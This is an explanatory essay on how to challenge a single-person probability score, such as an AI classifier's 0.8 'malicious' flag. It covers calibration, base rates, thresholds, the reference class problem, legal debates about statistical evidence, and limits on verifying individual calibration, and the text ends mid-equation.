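# Challenging an AI's Probability Judgment About One Person

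## What it means to give one person a probability

An individual probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or a system assigns to one outcome or fact about one person, such as an 80% chance that a defendant will commit another crime or that a machine wrote a student's essay. Statistical software and AI systems produce such numbers for courts, hospitals, banks and online services, and people can lose their liberty, a loan or an account because of them. Anyone who wants to challenge such a number has to know what it means and what evidence could count against it.

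In a hypothetical example, an AI company runs a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, over its users' activity. The classifier gives a user called Maya a score of 0.8 for "malicious". Her score is above the company's threshold for acting, so the system flags her account and the company suspends it. Maya replies that she has done nothing wrong.

Real services work similarly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, warns that the company may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds". If a developer supplies an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only a single user, after human review and warnings. The company admits that legitimate security work may occasionally be flagged. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes classifiers that help the company decide when to act against an account.

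### Why one result cannot refute 0.8

The score gave Maya a 0.2 chance of being harmless, so it is compatible with her turning out to be either harmless or malicious. Only a score of exactly 0 or 1 can be proved wrong by a single case. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, quote an old explanation by the UK's Met Office of its rain forecasts. If a day with an 80% forecast stays dry, the forecast "wasn't wrong, because it didn't say rain was certain". Such forecasts can be tested by checking whether it rains on about 80% of those days over a long run.

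A single result does provide a little evidence about which classifier is better. If a rival classifier had given Maya a 0.4 probability of being harmful, it would have put her chance of being harmless at 0.6, compared with 0.2 from the company's classifier. The fact that she was harmless therefore favours the rival by three to one, but it would take results from many people to establish that the rival is better.

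Maya might instead ask for the margin of error around her 0.8. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) explains why that would not help. He discusses critics of violence prediction who imagined a card game that a player wins 75% of the time and calculated a "95% confidence interval" of 12% to 99% for one deal. But the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and no interval in between usefully describes that. A margin of error does make sense for the observed rate in a group.

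The 0.8 could be a rate in some group that Maya belongs to, or it could be a personal probability, the odds at which an informed judge would bet on her being malicious. Dawid leans towards the second view and denies that there is any "objective" individual risk for the judge to get right. The judge earns trust by making forecasts that fit the outcomes across many people. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues instead that every probability becomes a single-case probability once somebody uses it. A patient deciding on a treatment, for example, can apply the figure only to their own life. Maya's company likewise treated the 0.8 as being about her when it suspended her account. These views differ on what the number means, but on either one, testing it requires other people's cases as well as hers.

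### Forecasts and present facts

Some individual probabilities concern future events, whose outcomes nobody can look up today. Dawid gives the example of COVR, a program for assessing violence risk. A typical output is that a person has a 26% likelihood of committing a violent act in the next several months.

Other probabilities concern something already true or false. Dawid also cites Barack Obama's remark that the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound was "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either in the building or not, and the raid showed which. ChatGPT's age checks, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, are a more everyday example. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as what the user talks about and what time of day they use it. An adult it classifies as a teenager can show a government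 ID or take a live selfie, depending on the country. If the check confirms they are an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen protections and stops predicting their age.

An ID can prove that a user is an adult, but it does not show that the estimate was badly made. Among 100 accounts with a calibrated score of 0.8 for "under 18", about 20 should belong to adults. The complaint that the score itself is wrong is separate and needs evidence about many people.

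Maya's case is more complicated than a question of age. Calling her "malicious" combines past facts (whether she sent these requests, and whether a client had hired her to test its security) with her intentions and a guess about what she will do next. A contract or a log can settle the past facts, but no document can settle her intentions or what she will do. Whether a machine wrote an essay is entirely a question of past fact. Drafts may help answer it, but a student has no evidence as decisive as a passport is for age.

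### Calibration and squared error

A score is calibrated if, among all the people who receive a score of *p*, the outcome occurs in a share *p* of cases. In symbols, with *Y* = 1 for a malicious user and *f(X)* for the score that the model computes from the user's data:

P(*Y* = 1 | *f(X)* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*.

In practice, an evaluator groups similar scores and compares each group's scores with how often the predicted event happened. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. With so few cases, luck could easily explain the gap.

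Squared error, also called the Brier score, is the squared gap between each score and the result (1 or 0), averaged over everyone. Lower is better. The table compares four invented models on the same ten users, five of whom are malicious.

| Model | Scores and results | Calibrated? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for all ten; 5 are malicious | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 for five, of whom 4 are malicious; 0.2 for five, of whom 1 is | Yes | 0.16 |
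| C | 1.0 for five, of whom 4 are malicious; 0 for five, of whom 1 is | No | 0.20 |
| D | 1.0 for the five malicious users; 0 for the rest | Yes | 0 |

Model A is calibrated but useless because it gives everyone the same probability. Model C sorts people exactly as B does, but its probabilities are too extreme. Squared error reflects both faults because it is the sum of what Silva Filho and colleagues call calibration loss, which comes from miscalibration, and refinement loss, which comes from grouping unlike people together. Model C has a calibration loss of 0.04 and a refinement loss of 0.16. Changing its 1.0 to 0.8 and its 0 to 0.2 reduces the calibration loss to 0 and leaves the refinement loss at 0.16, which matches B's losses.

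Now suppose Maya is the one harmless user among the five to whom B gives 0.8. B is calibrated for that group because four of the five are malicious. If all five were, 0.8 would be too low. Maya's squared error is 0.64 under B and only 0.25 under A, yet B is the better model, because calibration applies to the five people as a group. A forecast that is right for each person separately would have individual calibration, a far stronger property.

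### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the company has 1,000,000 users and 1,000 of them are malicious, so the base rate is one in a thousand. The classifier flags 90% of the malicious users, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, producing 9,990 false positives. Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, or about 8%.

The 8% is low because malicious users are rare, not because the classifier malfunctioned. If an engineer tested the same classifier on a sample of half malicious and half harmless users, about 99% of its flags would be right, and the engineer could honestly report that figure. OpenAI tells its users that a notice from its automated safety systems does not, by itself, mean the company has found a violation, and that caution is justified given numbers like these.

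If scores are calibrated on the company's real users, 80% of the people who score 0.8, as Maya did, are malicious, so the threshold for flagging must be far below 0.8 if only 8% of all flags are right. If the company flags only people who score near or above 0.8 and still finds just 8% of flags right, the scores are badly inflated.

Training a model on data with the wrong base rate can inflate its scores. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves how a probability must change when only the base rate changes. In odds, a score of 0.8 is 4 to 1. If half the users in the training data were malicious, the starting odds there were 1 to 1. Among the company's users the starting odds are 1 to 999, so Maya's corrected odds are 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. The correction assumes that malicious users in the training data resemble malicious users in the population,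 and likewise for harmless ones. Even as a rough guide, it shows that a score can depend heavily on the training data's base rate, which Maya will never see.

### Where the threshold comes from

A probability does not decide anything until someone weighs the possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a user is malicious, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending the account is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(wrong action). Leaving it open is a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × C(missed case). Suspension is the cheaper choice when

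(1 − *p*) × C(wrong action) < *p* × C(missed case),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(wrong action) / (C(wrong action) + C(missed case)).

If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Maya's probability is exactly 0.8, so the expected costs of suspending her and not suspending her are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), and the rule permits either choice. If a missed case is instead four times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the company would suspend people who are probably innocent. Elkan regards this as quite rational in some settings. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

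The same reasoning can justify acting on the flags that are right only 8% of the time. Suspending all 10,890 people does less harm than suspending none if a missed case is more than about 11 times as harmful as a wrongful suspension (9,990 divided by 900). Whether it is that harmful is a judgement that can't be made from statistics about the classifier.

*To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that the formula needs calibrated probabilities; scores that only rank people from less to more suspicious are not enough. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that where costs differ from case to case, each case gets its own threshold. If Maya's livelihood depends on the account, that is an argument for a higher threshold in her case, but it doesn't change the 0.8.

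### Outcomes that nobody sees

Once the company has suspended Maya, she cannot show what she would have done with the account, which is the result that would have tested the score. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and bail is their standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how detention before trial hides whether the defendant would have appeared in court and whether they would have committed another crime, which are the outcomes a risk score is meant to predict.

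Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and detains 40, and 12 of those released offend. The observed rate is 20%, but if the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% (if none of the detained had offended) to 52% (if all of them had). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns against assuming that the detained would have behaved like released people with similar records, since something missing from the data may have influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome.

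Medicine has the same difficulty. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where nobody ever observes whether some patients could have recovered. It evaluates those cases against experts' guesses at what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. It also mentions earlier work that recovers some of the missing outcomes by using differences between decision-makers, such as when a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would detain. An automatic threshold treats everyone at 0.8 alike, so it doesn't produce even those outcomes. For the part of "malicious" that concerns Maya's future conduct, the company may have no outcomes at all from people with her score.

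### Five things to challenge

The suspension depended on the input data, the comparison group, the model, the threshold and the procedure. Maya can challenge some of these herself, but only an overseer can challenge the others. An overseer here means anyone with access to the system's records across many users, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court or the company's own review staff.

| Target | A question in Maya's case | Who can reach it |
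|---|---|---|
| Input data | Did she send these requests, and does the record omit that a client authorised them? | Maya, who holds the evidence; an overseer can check it against the logs |
| Comparison group | Should the company compare her with all users or with professional security testers? | An overseer, who can compute the rate in each group; Maya can propose a group |
| Model | Are 80% of the people who score 0.8 in fact malicious? | An overseer |
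| Threshold | What costs did the company assume? | An overseer; Maya can say what the suspension costs her |
| Procedure | Did a human look at the case, and did the company give reasons? | Maya for her own case; an overseer for everyone's |

Dawid allows that a person might appeal because a score left out relevant information specific to their case, and says the person must make that argument. Maya can't make it unless she knows what the company thinks she did. One ChatGPT subscriber complained in a forum post, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, that the warning did not identify the activity behind it.

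The comparison group is also a choice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid suggests that a statute could fix which characteristics a risk score may use. That would move the argument from Maya's appeal to a legislature.

Companies already offer ways to challenge procedure. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to log in and fill out a form so its safeguards team can investigate why the account was disabled. OpenAI refers developers to its support staff if they want access back before a seven-day restriction ends.

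## The choice of comparison group

To estimate the probability that Maya is malicious, somebody has to decide which other people count as similar to her. She is a user of the service, a woman, a security tester, and one of the people who sent a certain kind of request last month, and the share of malicious people may differ between these groups. This is the reference class problem, where the reference class is the group whose observed rate is used as one member's probability. Machine learning still requires this choice, because a trained classifier in effect groups people using whatever data its designers supplied, and a different design could have grouped Maya with different people.

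### From Venn to Hájek

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his invented example, a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both rates can be true, but they support opposite advice for an Englishman with tuberculosis. He needs the rate among English people with tuberculosis, which neither figure provides. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

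Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every account of probability that offers real guidance. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. But somebody who treats Maya's 0.8 as a personal betting probability still has to decide which facts about her should shape the bet. Accepting any odds at all would avoid the problem, but it would leave the company with no reason to rely on the number.

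Hájek separates two forms of the problem. The metaphysical form is the question of what makes one of the rates for Maya's groups *the* probability that she is malicious. He answers that none of them is, because a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. P(malicious | user) and P(malicious | security tester) can therefore both be correct, and neither is the value of P(malicious) on its own.

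Treating conditional probabilities as basic reverses the usual order of definition. Textbooks start with unconditional probabilities and define a conditional one as a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). In an earlier paper, Hájek argued that conditional probabilities can exist even when this ratio can't be calculated, for instance because B has probability zero or the unconditional probabilities are undefined. The probability that a fair coin lands heads if tossed is one half, even if nobody can assign a probability to the toss itself.

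The epistemic form of the problem is how to choose the conditional probability that should guide a decision. Hájek concedes that treating conditional probability as basic does not solve it. Even if the company accepts that Maya has one probability as a user and another as a tester, it still has to decide whether to suspend her.

### Alfred at the rodeo

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a case about a rodeo whose organisers know how many people got in without paying but not which ones. In Renée Bolinger's 2020 variant, the organisers also know something about two smaller groups.

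| Group | Members | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attendees | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Former scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

Alfred is the only Canadian former scout who attended, so the organisers have no separate non-payment rate for Canadian former scouts. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on the group he is compared with. Bolinger uses the case to show that the same evidence can support several competing probabilities.

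These particular counts prove that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, he would be the one former scout and the one Canadian who didn't pay, so the other nine scouts and the other two Canadians would all have paid. Nobody except Alfred belongs to both groups, so that would make eleven payers, but there were only ten. Alfred therefore paid, along with eight other former scouts and one other Canadian, and nobody else at the rodeo did.

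The probability that he did not pay is therefore 0, which is not the rate in any of the three classes. It follows from the counts and the fact that the two groups overlap only in Alfred. The same can happen with a company's data. An overseer who receives only a list of group rates should ask how the groups overlap or, better, ask for a table with a row for each person. Maya would rarely get to see such a table.

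The dilemma returns if 20 people paid instead of 10 and the other counts stay the same. Ten of the payers were neither scouts nor Canadians if Alfred paid, and nine were if he did not. Both possibilities fit the counts, and the three rates of non-payment are now 0.98, 0.1 and 0.33.

To get a single answer, we now have to assume something about how scouting and nationality combine. If nationality makes no difference among scouts, the probability that Alfred did not pay is 0.1. If scouting makes no difference among Canadians, it is 0.33. A statistician might instead treat every arrangement of payers that fits the counts as equally likely. If Alfred paid, the scout who did not pay could be any of the nine others, and the Canadian who did not pay could be either of the other two, which gives 18 combinations. Ten of the remaining 988 people must then have paid, compared with nine if Alfred did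 not pay, and there are 97.9 times as many ways to choose ten as nine. Arrangements in which he paid therefore outnumber the rest by about 1,762 to 1 (18 × 97.9), and the probability that he did not pay is about 0.0006.

That last figure is so low because scouts and Canadians both paid far more often than everyone else, and under the assumption, these two facts reinforce each other. But the assumption could easily be wrong. For example, a scout leader may have bought tickets for the nine local scouts and forgotten Alfred, who was visiting, which would fit the counts equally well.

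### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works for Venn's traveller if a doctor has good records of English patients with tuberculosis, but it does not work for Alfred. His narrowest class contains only himself, and its rate is what the organisers are trying to find out. The next narrowest classes are scouts and Canadians, and neither lies inside the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) adapts a definition from Hájek, under which the reference class problem arises when a person belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other.

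The word "reliable" in Reichenbach's rule also leaves room for choice, because the rule sets no limit on how uncertain the rate can be. Narrowing the class makes its members more like Maya but leaves fewer of them, so the rate is less certain. If 20 of 25 people in a class are malicious, the usual 95% margin of error on the 80% rate is about 16 percentage points either way. If 2,000 of 2,500 are, it is about 1.6 points.

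The American philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter standard. He wanted reference classes to be "objectively homogeneous", which, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* explains, means that no further division of the class changes the rate. Chang and colleagues retell an incident that shows the appeal of this standard. At a club in Washington, a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, but Franklin was a member. He pointed out that all the attendants wore uniforms. So none of the people without a uniform were attendants, and dividing them further by race could not change that rate.

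Few real classes are this homogeneous. Showing that a class is homogeneous would require ruling out every possible division, which finite data cannot do. The standard also has to exclude divisions based on the outcome itself, since separating malicious users from harmless ones always changes the rate. Showing that a class is *not* homogeneous is much easier, because it takes only one legitimate division with a clearly different rate. Salmon's standard is close to unusable as a rule for choosing a class, but it gives a challenger a reason to look for such a division.

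Reichenbach and Salmon both start from groups to derive a probability for an individual. Dawid shows how that can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. He fails 10% of his other exams, and 60% of the other students fail statistics. Each figure is a reasonable estimate of his risk of failing for somebody who has only that information, but neither uses everything there is to know about both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam. If students can retake exams, Karl's record on repeated attempts at statistics would give a third figure.

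In Dawid's account, exchangeability justifies using a group's rate for one of its members. Members are exchangeable for a judge who has no information that distinguishes them, even if they actually differ, so swapping their names would not change the judge's probabilities. Once the judge learns that Karl is unusually bright, he is no longer exchangeable with the others, and the overall failure rate stops being the right probability for him, though it remains the correct rate for the group. Similarly, a rate for all users could stop being the right probability for Maya once there is evidence that she works as a security tester.

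Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a probability for each individual, wherever it came from. He requires the forecasts to be calibrated in every subset that a computable rule could pick out from the available information. Over an endless sequence of cases, any two sets of forecasts that meet this requirement must come to agree. Chang and colleagues treat this result as the basis for a solution to the reference class problem.

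The result is of limited use for one person because, as Dawid stresses, the values depend on the information base and usually cannot be computed. Two companies with different logs about Maya could be approaching different correct probabilities for her, and neither has the endless sequence of users that the result assumes. More practical methods require only calibration within a large, stated collection of groups, which researchers call multicalibration. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce disagreement between models over many people, but accepts that they cannot solve the problem for a single individual.

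### What calibration within a group leaves open

A company might answer Maya by showing that its scores are calibrated for women and for men separately. Writers on algorithmic fairness often say this property ensures that a score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that it does not, because each person belongs to many groups at once.

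Suppose 1,000 of the company's users score 0.8, and a later investigation establishes which of them were malicious.

| Group among users who score 0.8 | Users | Malicious | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Men | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Security testers | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 790 | 0.88 |

The score is calibrated for women and for men but badly wrong for security testers. Maya is both a woman and a security tester. Anyone who trusts her 0.8 because the score is calibrated for women assumes that sex is the relevant class and occupation is not. Hu objects that people who use the "same meaning" argument make this assumption without defending it. Adding "on average" does not help, because it doesn't specify which group's average should apply to her.

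The company could not avoid the problem by calibrating its scores for every group, because Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. For any imperfect model, one can form a group of just the people it got wrong. For example, the 200 harmless users in the table all scored 0.8 although none was malicious, so the score is miscalibrated for that group.

Nobody could have picked out those 200 people in advance, so a company can hardly be faulted for failing a test that uses the answers. But the "same meaning" argument still fails, because security testers are an ordinary group that the company could have identified beforehand. In *Ewert v. Canada*, an Indigenous prisoner objected to assessment tools whose accuracy for Indigenous people nobody had established.

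*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) offers a basis for a reply to Hu. In this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which involves choosing what to consider and what to ignore. Even the one-in-six chance for a die depends on ignoring small differences in how people throw it. Since no method avoids such choices, it is sensible to use one that is calibrated on the sets of cases that matter for the decision.

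Höltgen defines predictions as calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. The sets that matter are those in which the decision-maker cares equally about every case. If the predictions are calibrated on each of those sets, the expected benefits and harms add up to the total that actually results.

The table shows why the sets matter. If the company suspends all 1,000 users, the scores predict 200 wrongful suspensions, and there are indeed 200. An accurate total is enough if every wrongful suspension does the same harm. But suppose a wrongful suspension does 10 units of harm to a security tester, because it interrupts paid work, and 1 unit to anybody else. The scores predict 20 harmless testers and 180 other harmless users, or 380 units of harm. The true numbers are 90 and 110, or 1,010 units. Although the scores were calibrated for the 1,000 users taken together,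 they led the company to underestimate the harm by almost two thirds.

This reply concedes most of Hu's argument. It drops the idea that a score has one meaning for each person and requires only that the numbers be useful for a purpose. But that leaves open whose purpose counts. The company is making thousands of suspensions and cares about the total, while Maya faces only one, and a method that gets the total right may still treat her badly. An overseer can use Höltgen's condition to check whether the scores serve stated purposes, but not to decide whether testers should have been among the groups the company cared about.

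### Acting against one person on statistics about others

Even a well-chosen class is open to the objection that it consists of other people. In Cohen's original rodeo example, 1,000 people attended and 499 paid, so the probability that any given attendee did not pay is 0.501. Civil courts commonly ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers could in theory sue all 1,000 and win every case, including 499 against people who had bought tickets. Most people find that unacceptable, but it is hard to say why, since a court will usually hear an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time, and that evidence is also uncertain.

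The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the difference lies in causation. Evidence about an individual has to be causally connected in the right way to what that individual did. A witness's report that Alfred climbed the fence normally exists because Alfred climbed the fence, whereas the number of unsold tickets has no such connection to him. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, which they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would not have led us to the same belief had the accused been innocent. The ticket count fails this test because it would be almost unchanged if Alfred had paid. They also give courts a practical reason to care about sensitivity. If people know that a court will hold them liable on the basis of the crowd's behaviour, they have less reason to pay for a ticket, because paying does little to protect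 them.

Michael Blome-Tillmann objected to both proposals in 2015. Suppose an honest and normally reliable witness makes a mistake, and a court convicts an innocent person. The person's crime did not cause the testimony, because they committed none, and the witness testified against them even though they were innocent. The testimony therefore fails both the causation test and the sensitivity test. Yet it still seems to be individual evidence, even though it misled the court. He concluded that neither causation nor sensitivity captures the distinction.

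Jorgensen (2021) argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that before seriously harming someone, a decision-maker needs a probability that is both high and resilient, meaning that few new pieces of information could push it below the threshold. The rodeo figure is not resilient, since a ticket stub would overturn it. The more harmful the action, the more resilient the probability must be. This explains why even a rate of 0.99 may not be enough, without treating all statistics as worthless. It also suggests that the company should have looked for a contract before suspending Maya, since finding one could have changed the answer.

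In Jorgensen's view, the right to be treated as an individual protects people from being burdened because of what others have done. It allows some statistical prediction, so long as people know the predictors in advance and can control them, and any unavoidable burdens are shared fairly or outweighed by benefits to the same people. By that standard, a company has a better case for using the requests Maya sent than for using her age or where she lives.

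The case of Charles Shonubi shows how these objections differ. Officers at New York's JFK airport arrested him in December 1991 with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract, containing 427.4 grams. The court concluded that he had made eight smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The trial judge at first multiplied 427.4 by eight to get about 3,419 grams. After an appeals court rejected that, the government's statistician, David Boyum, estimated the total from records of other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between Shonubi's first and last known trips. As in Dawid's exam example, one estimate came from the person's own record and the other from different people in the same situation.

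The appeals court rejected the second estimate too and directed the trial judge to sentence Shonubi on the 427.4 grams alone. Jorgensen reports that Judge Newman required "evidence that points specifically to [behavior] for which the defendant is responsible". On this reasoning, better statistics about other smugglers would not have helped the government.

Shonubi was compared with Nigerians caught at JFK, and a 2001 article on the case by Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson drew attention to that choice of class. Chang and colleagues list alternatives, such as smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers living in New Jersey, or toll booth operators, since that was his job. Each would give a different estimate of how much heroin he had carried before, but they are not equally good. A class of toll booth operators ignores the heroin that officers had just found inside him, which is plainly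 relevant to the estimate. Using his nationality needs more defence. Jorgensen reads Colyvan and his co-authors as suggesting a right not to bear extra burdens because of one's social identity, a reading that the legal scholar Peter Tillers considered too idealistic.

Maya's score falls between the two kinds of evidence. It is based partly on requests she sent herself, so it is more closely tied to her conduct than a ticket count is to Alfred's. But the step from those requests to "malicious" depends on what the company knows about other people who sent similar ones. It is therefore useful to ask the company about the score's sensitivity, even if sensitivity does not define individual evidence. If a criminal and an authorised tester would have sent the same requests and received the same score, the score does not help to tell them apart, and the company needs other evidence that does.

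### Everyone who might send the same message

Suspicion also affects how an AI model replies to its users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. For example, the message might ask which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Some senders might intend harm, but most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find. Anthropic concludes that it is probably fine for Claude to say which chemicals not to combine, but that Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making such gases at home.

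The reference class here is everyone who might plausibly send that message in that context. Anthropic's choice of this group makes sense because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing and will give similar answers to many people who send the same words. Its decisions are therefore "more like policies than individual choices", and the right group to consider when choosing a policy is the people it affects.

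The right reply depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of harmful senders. Anthropic says Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one in 1,000 users, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Under the threshold formula, refusing at one in 1,000 makes sense if a harmful reply is at least 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. Other tasks would be fine even if most people asking meant harm, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the rest is high.

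A refusal under such a rule is therefore not a judgment about the person who asked. If 999 of 1,000 senders are harmless, each sender has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and Claude may still refuse them all. Anthropic says that when Claude declines a request that is almost always benign, it can do so without judgment and acknowledge that the user is probably not malicious. A company could not use the same one-in-1,000 figure to justify suspending Maya, because losing an account is far worse than losing one answer.

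The exercise leaves out facts about the sender that are not in the context, such as a client's contract or years of ordinary use. Claude also imagines the proportions. It has no survey of who asks about household chemicals, so nobody can check whether its answer is calibrated unless the company collects outcomes separately.

What a user writes can change the comparison group considerably. Anthropic says Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who asks how to whittle one in order to kill their sister. Claude can also stay wary afterwards, even if the user claims to have been joking. The user's own words are the reason for suspicion in this case, so Claude has little need to consider other people.

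Unverified reassurances are weaker evidence than verified ones, because dishonest people can offer them too. Suppose that, of 1,000 people asking for help to break into a computer system, 300 are authorised testers and 700 are intruders. All the testers mention their authorisation, and so do 200 of the intruders. Of the 500 people who mention it, 300 (60%) are genuine, compared with 30% of everyone who asks. If the company then checks with the clients and none of the intruders can produce a real contract, 100% of those who pass the check are genuine. Maya's claim that a client hired her is therefore some evidence that she is authorised even if nobody checks it, and much stronger evidence if a check confirms it.

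### Asking for the class, and offering a better one

Maya can reasonably ask which people the 0.8 describes, how many there were, how the company established which of them were malicious, and what it knew about her that it didn't use to define the class. The answers may be revealing, as in a case Dawid discusses. The actress Angelina Jolie, who carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure appears to have come from a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either BRCA1 or BRCA2. A patient who knows this can see that the number was an upper limit and that it also covered carriers of a different gene.

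She can also propose a better comparison group. Her proposal will be stronger if membership can be checked without knowing who turned out to be malicious, if the group is large enough to give a stable rate, and if it uses a relevant fact that the company ignored. In the invented figures above, the group of security testers who score 0.8 meets these conditions, and 10 of its 100 members were malicious.

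Suppose 10 of those 100 testers had opened their accounts within the past week, and 7 of the 10 were malicious. If Maya's account is also new, the company can argue for a probability of 0.7 instead of her 0.1. She can object that ten people are too few, since the margin of error is almost 30 percentage points either way. The company can respond that it would be reckless to ignore those ten cases.

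The rate can be 0.8 for everyone with Maya's score, 0.1 for the testers among them, and 0.7 for testers with new accounts, all at the same time. Maya's proposal therefore cannot prove the 0.8 false, but it can require the company to explain why it used that rate to suspend her when it could have checked the rate for people who do her job.

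## Proofs that one person's probability cannot be checked

Maya and the company could keep proposing narrower groups until Maya was the only person in hers. A forecast has individual calibration if it is right for each individual person, and many people assume that a score about them has this property. Several mathematical proofs show that ordinary data cannot establish whether it does. Each person supplies only one result, because a given month or parole period happens only once.

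### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the company estimates that each of 1,000 users has a 0.5 chance of misusing their account in the next month. No two users have the same record, and the company watches each of them for that one month. About 500 misuse their accounts.

Two different worlds could produce this. In world A, every user really has a 0.5 chance. In world B, a separate coin toss before the month began settled what each user would do, and the company's records don't show how the coins landed.

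| User | Chance in world A | Chance in world B | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.5 | 0 | No misuse |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | Misuse |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 1 | Misuse |
| Dev | 0.5 | 0 | No misuse |

The forecast of 0.5 is right for everyone in world A and off by 0.5 for everyone in world B. Any given list of 1,000 results has the same probability in both worlds, (1/2)^1000, so no calculation on the results can provide evidence for one world over the other. The forecast's squared error is 0.25 in both. If it passes an auditor's test on 95% of the datasets from world A, it also passes on 95% of those from world B. The same problem would remain with a million users, because each possible list of results would still be equally likely in both worlds.

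Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, make the same argument about rain. Either every day has a one-in-two chance of rain, or God chose the wet days at random before the start of time. They conclude that nobody can be sure of learning individual probabilities from outcomes alone, and they doubt that this is a meaningful goal. Facts that are already settled, such as who wrote a student's essay, resemble the second case, where the outcomes were fixed in advance.

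The argument also works for a score of 0.8. If 800 of the 1,000 people who score 0.8 go on to misuse their accounts, perhaps all 1,000 had a 0.8 chance of doing so, or perhaps 800 were certain to do it and 200 were certain not to. If Maya does nothing wrong, she either had a 0.8 chance of misusing her account or no chance at all, and the company's records would be the same in both cases.

Data can still refute a forecast. If only 300 of the 1,000 users misuse their accounts, 0.5 is too high on average. Roth and colleagues point out that if a rival forecaster predicts new users' behaviour more accurately, anyone who believed that everybody's chance was 0.5 must abandon that belief. The two-world argument therefore supports a forecast only until someone finds a pattern that the forecast missed.

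*Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about risks that change over time. Suppose 200 people leave prison, and half of them have a 50% chance of reoffending each month while the other half have a 10% chance. On average, 60 of the 200 (30%) reoffend in the first month and 34 of the remaining 140 (24%) in the second. Nobody's risk has changed, but the rate falls because more of the high-risk people have already reoffended and are no longer counted. The totals would be the same if everyone's risk had fallen from 30% to 24%.

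### A theorem about tests

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a theorem of this kind for outcomes on a numerical scale, such as a credit rating. The theorem does not directly cover yes-or-no outcomes like Maya's, and it uses a more complicated definition of individual calibration.

Their forecaster takes a person's features *x* and produces a whole distribution, *h[x]*, which gives the probability that the outcome will be at or below each value. If the forecast gives an applicant a 30% chance of a rating of 600 or less, and the rating turns out to be 600, the outcome falls at the 30th percentile of the forecast. *h[x](Y)* stands for that percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is right for people with features *x*, the outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The error for such a person is therefore the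 gap between the real distribution of percentiles and an even one:

err(*x*) = ∫₀¹ |P(*h[x](Y)* ≤ *r*) − *r*| d*r*.

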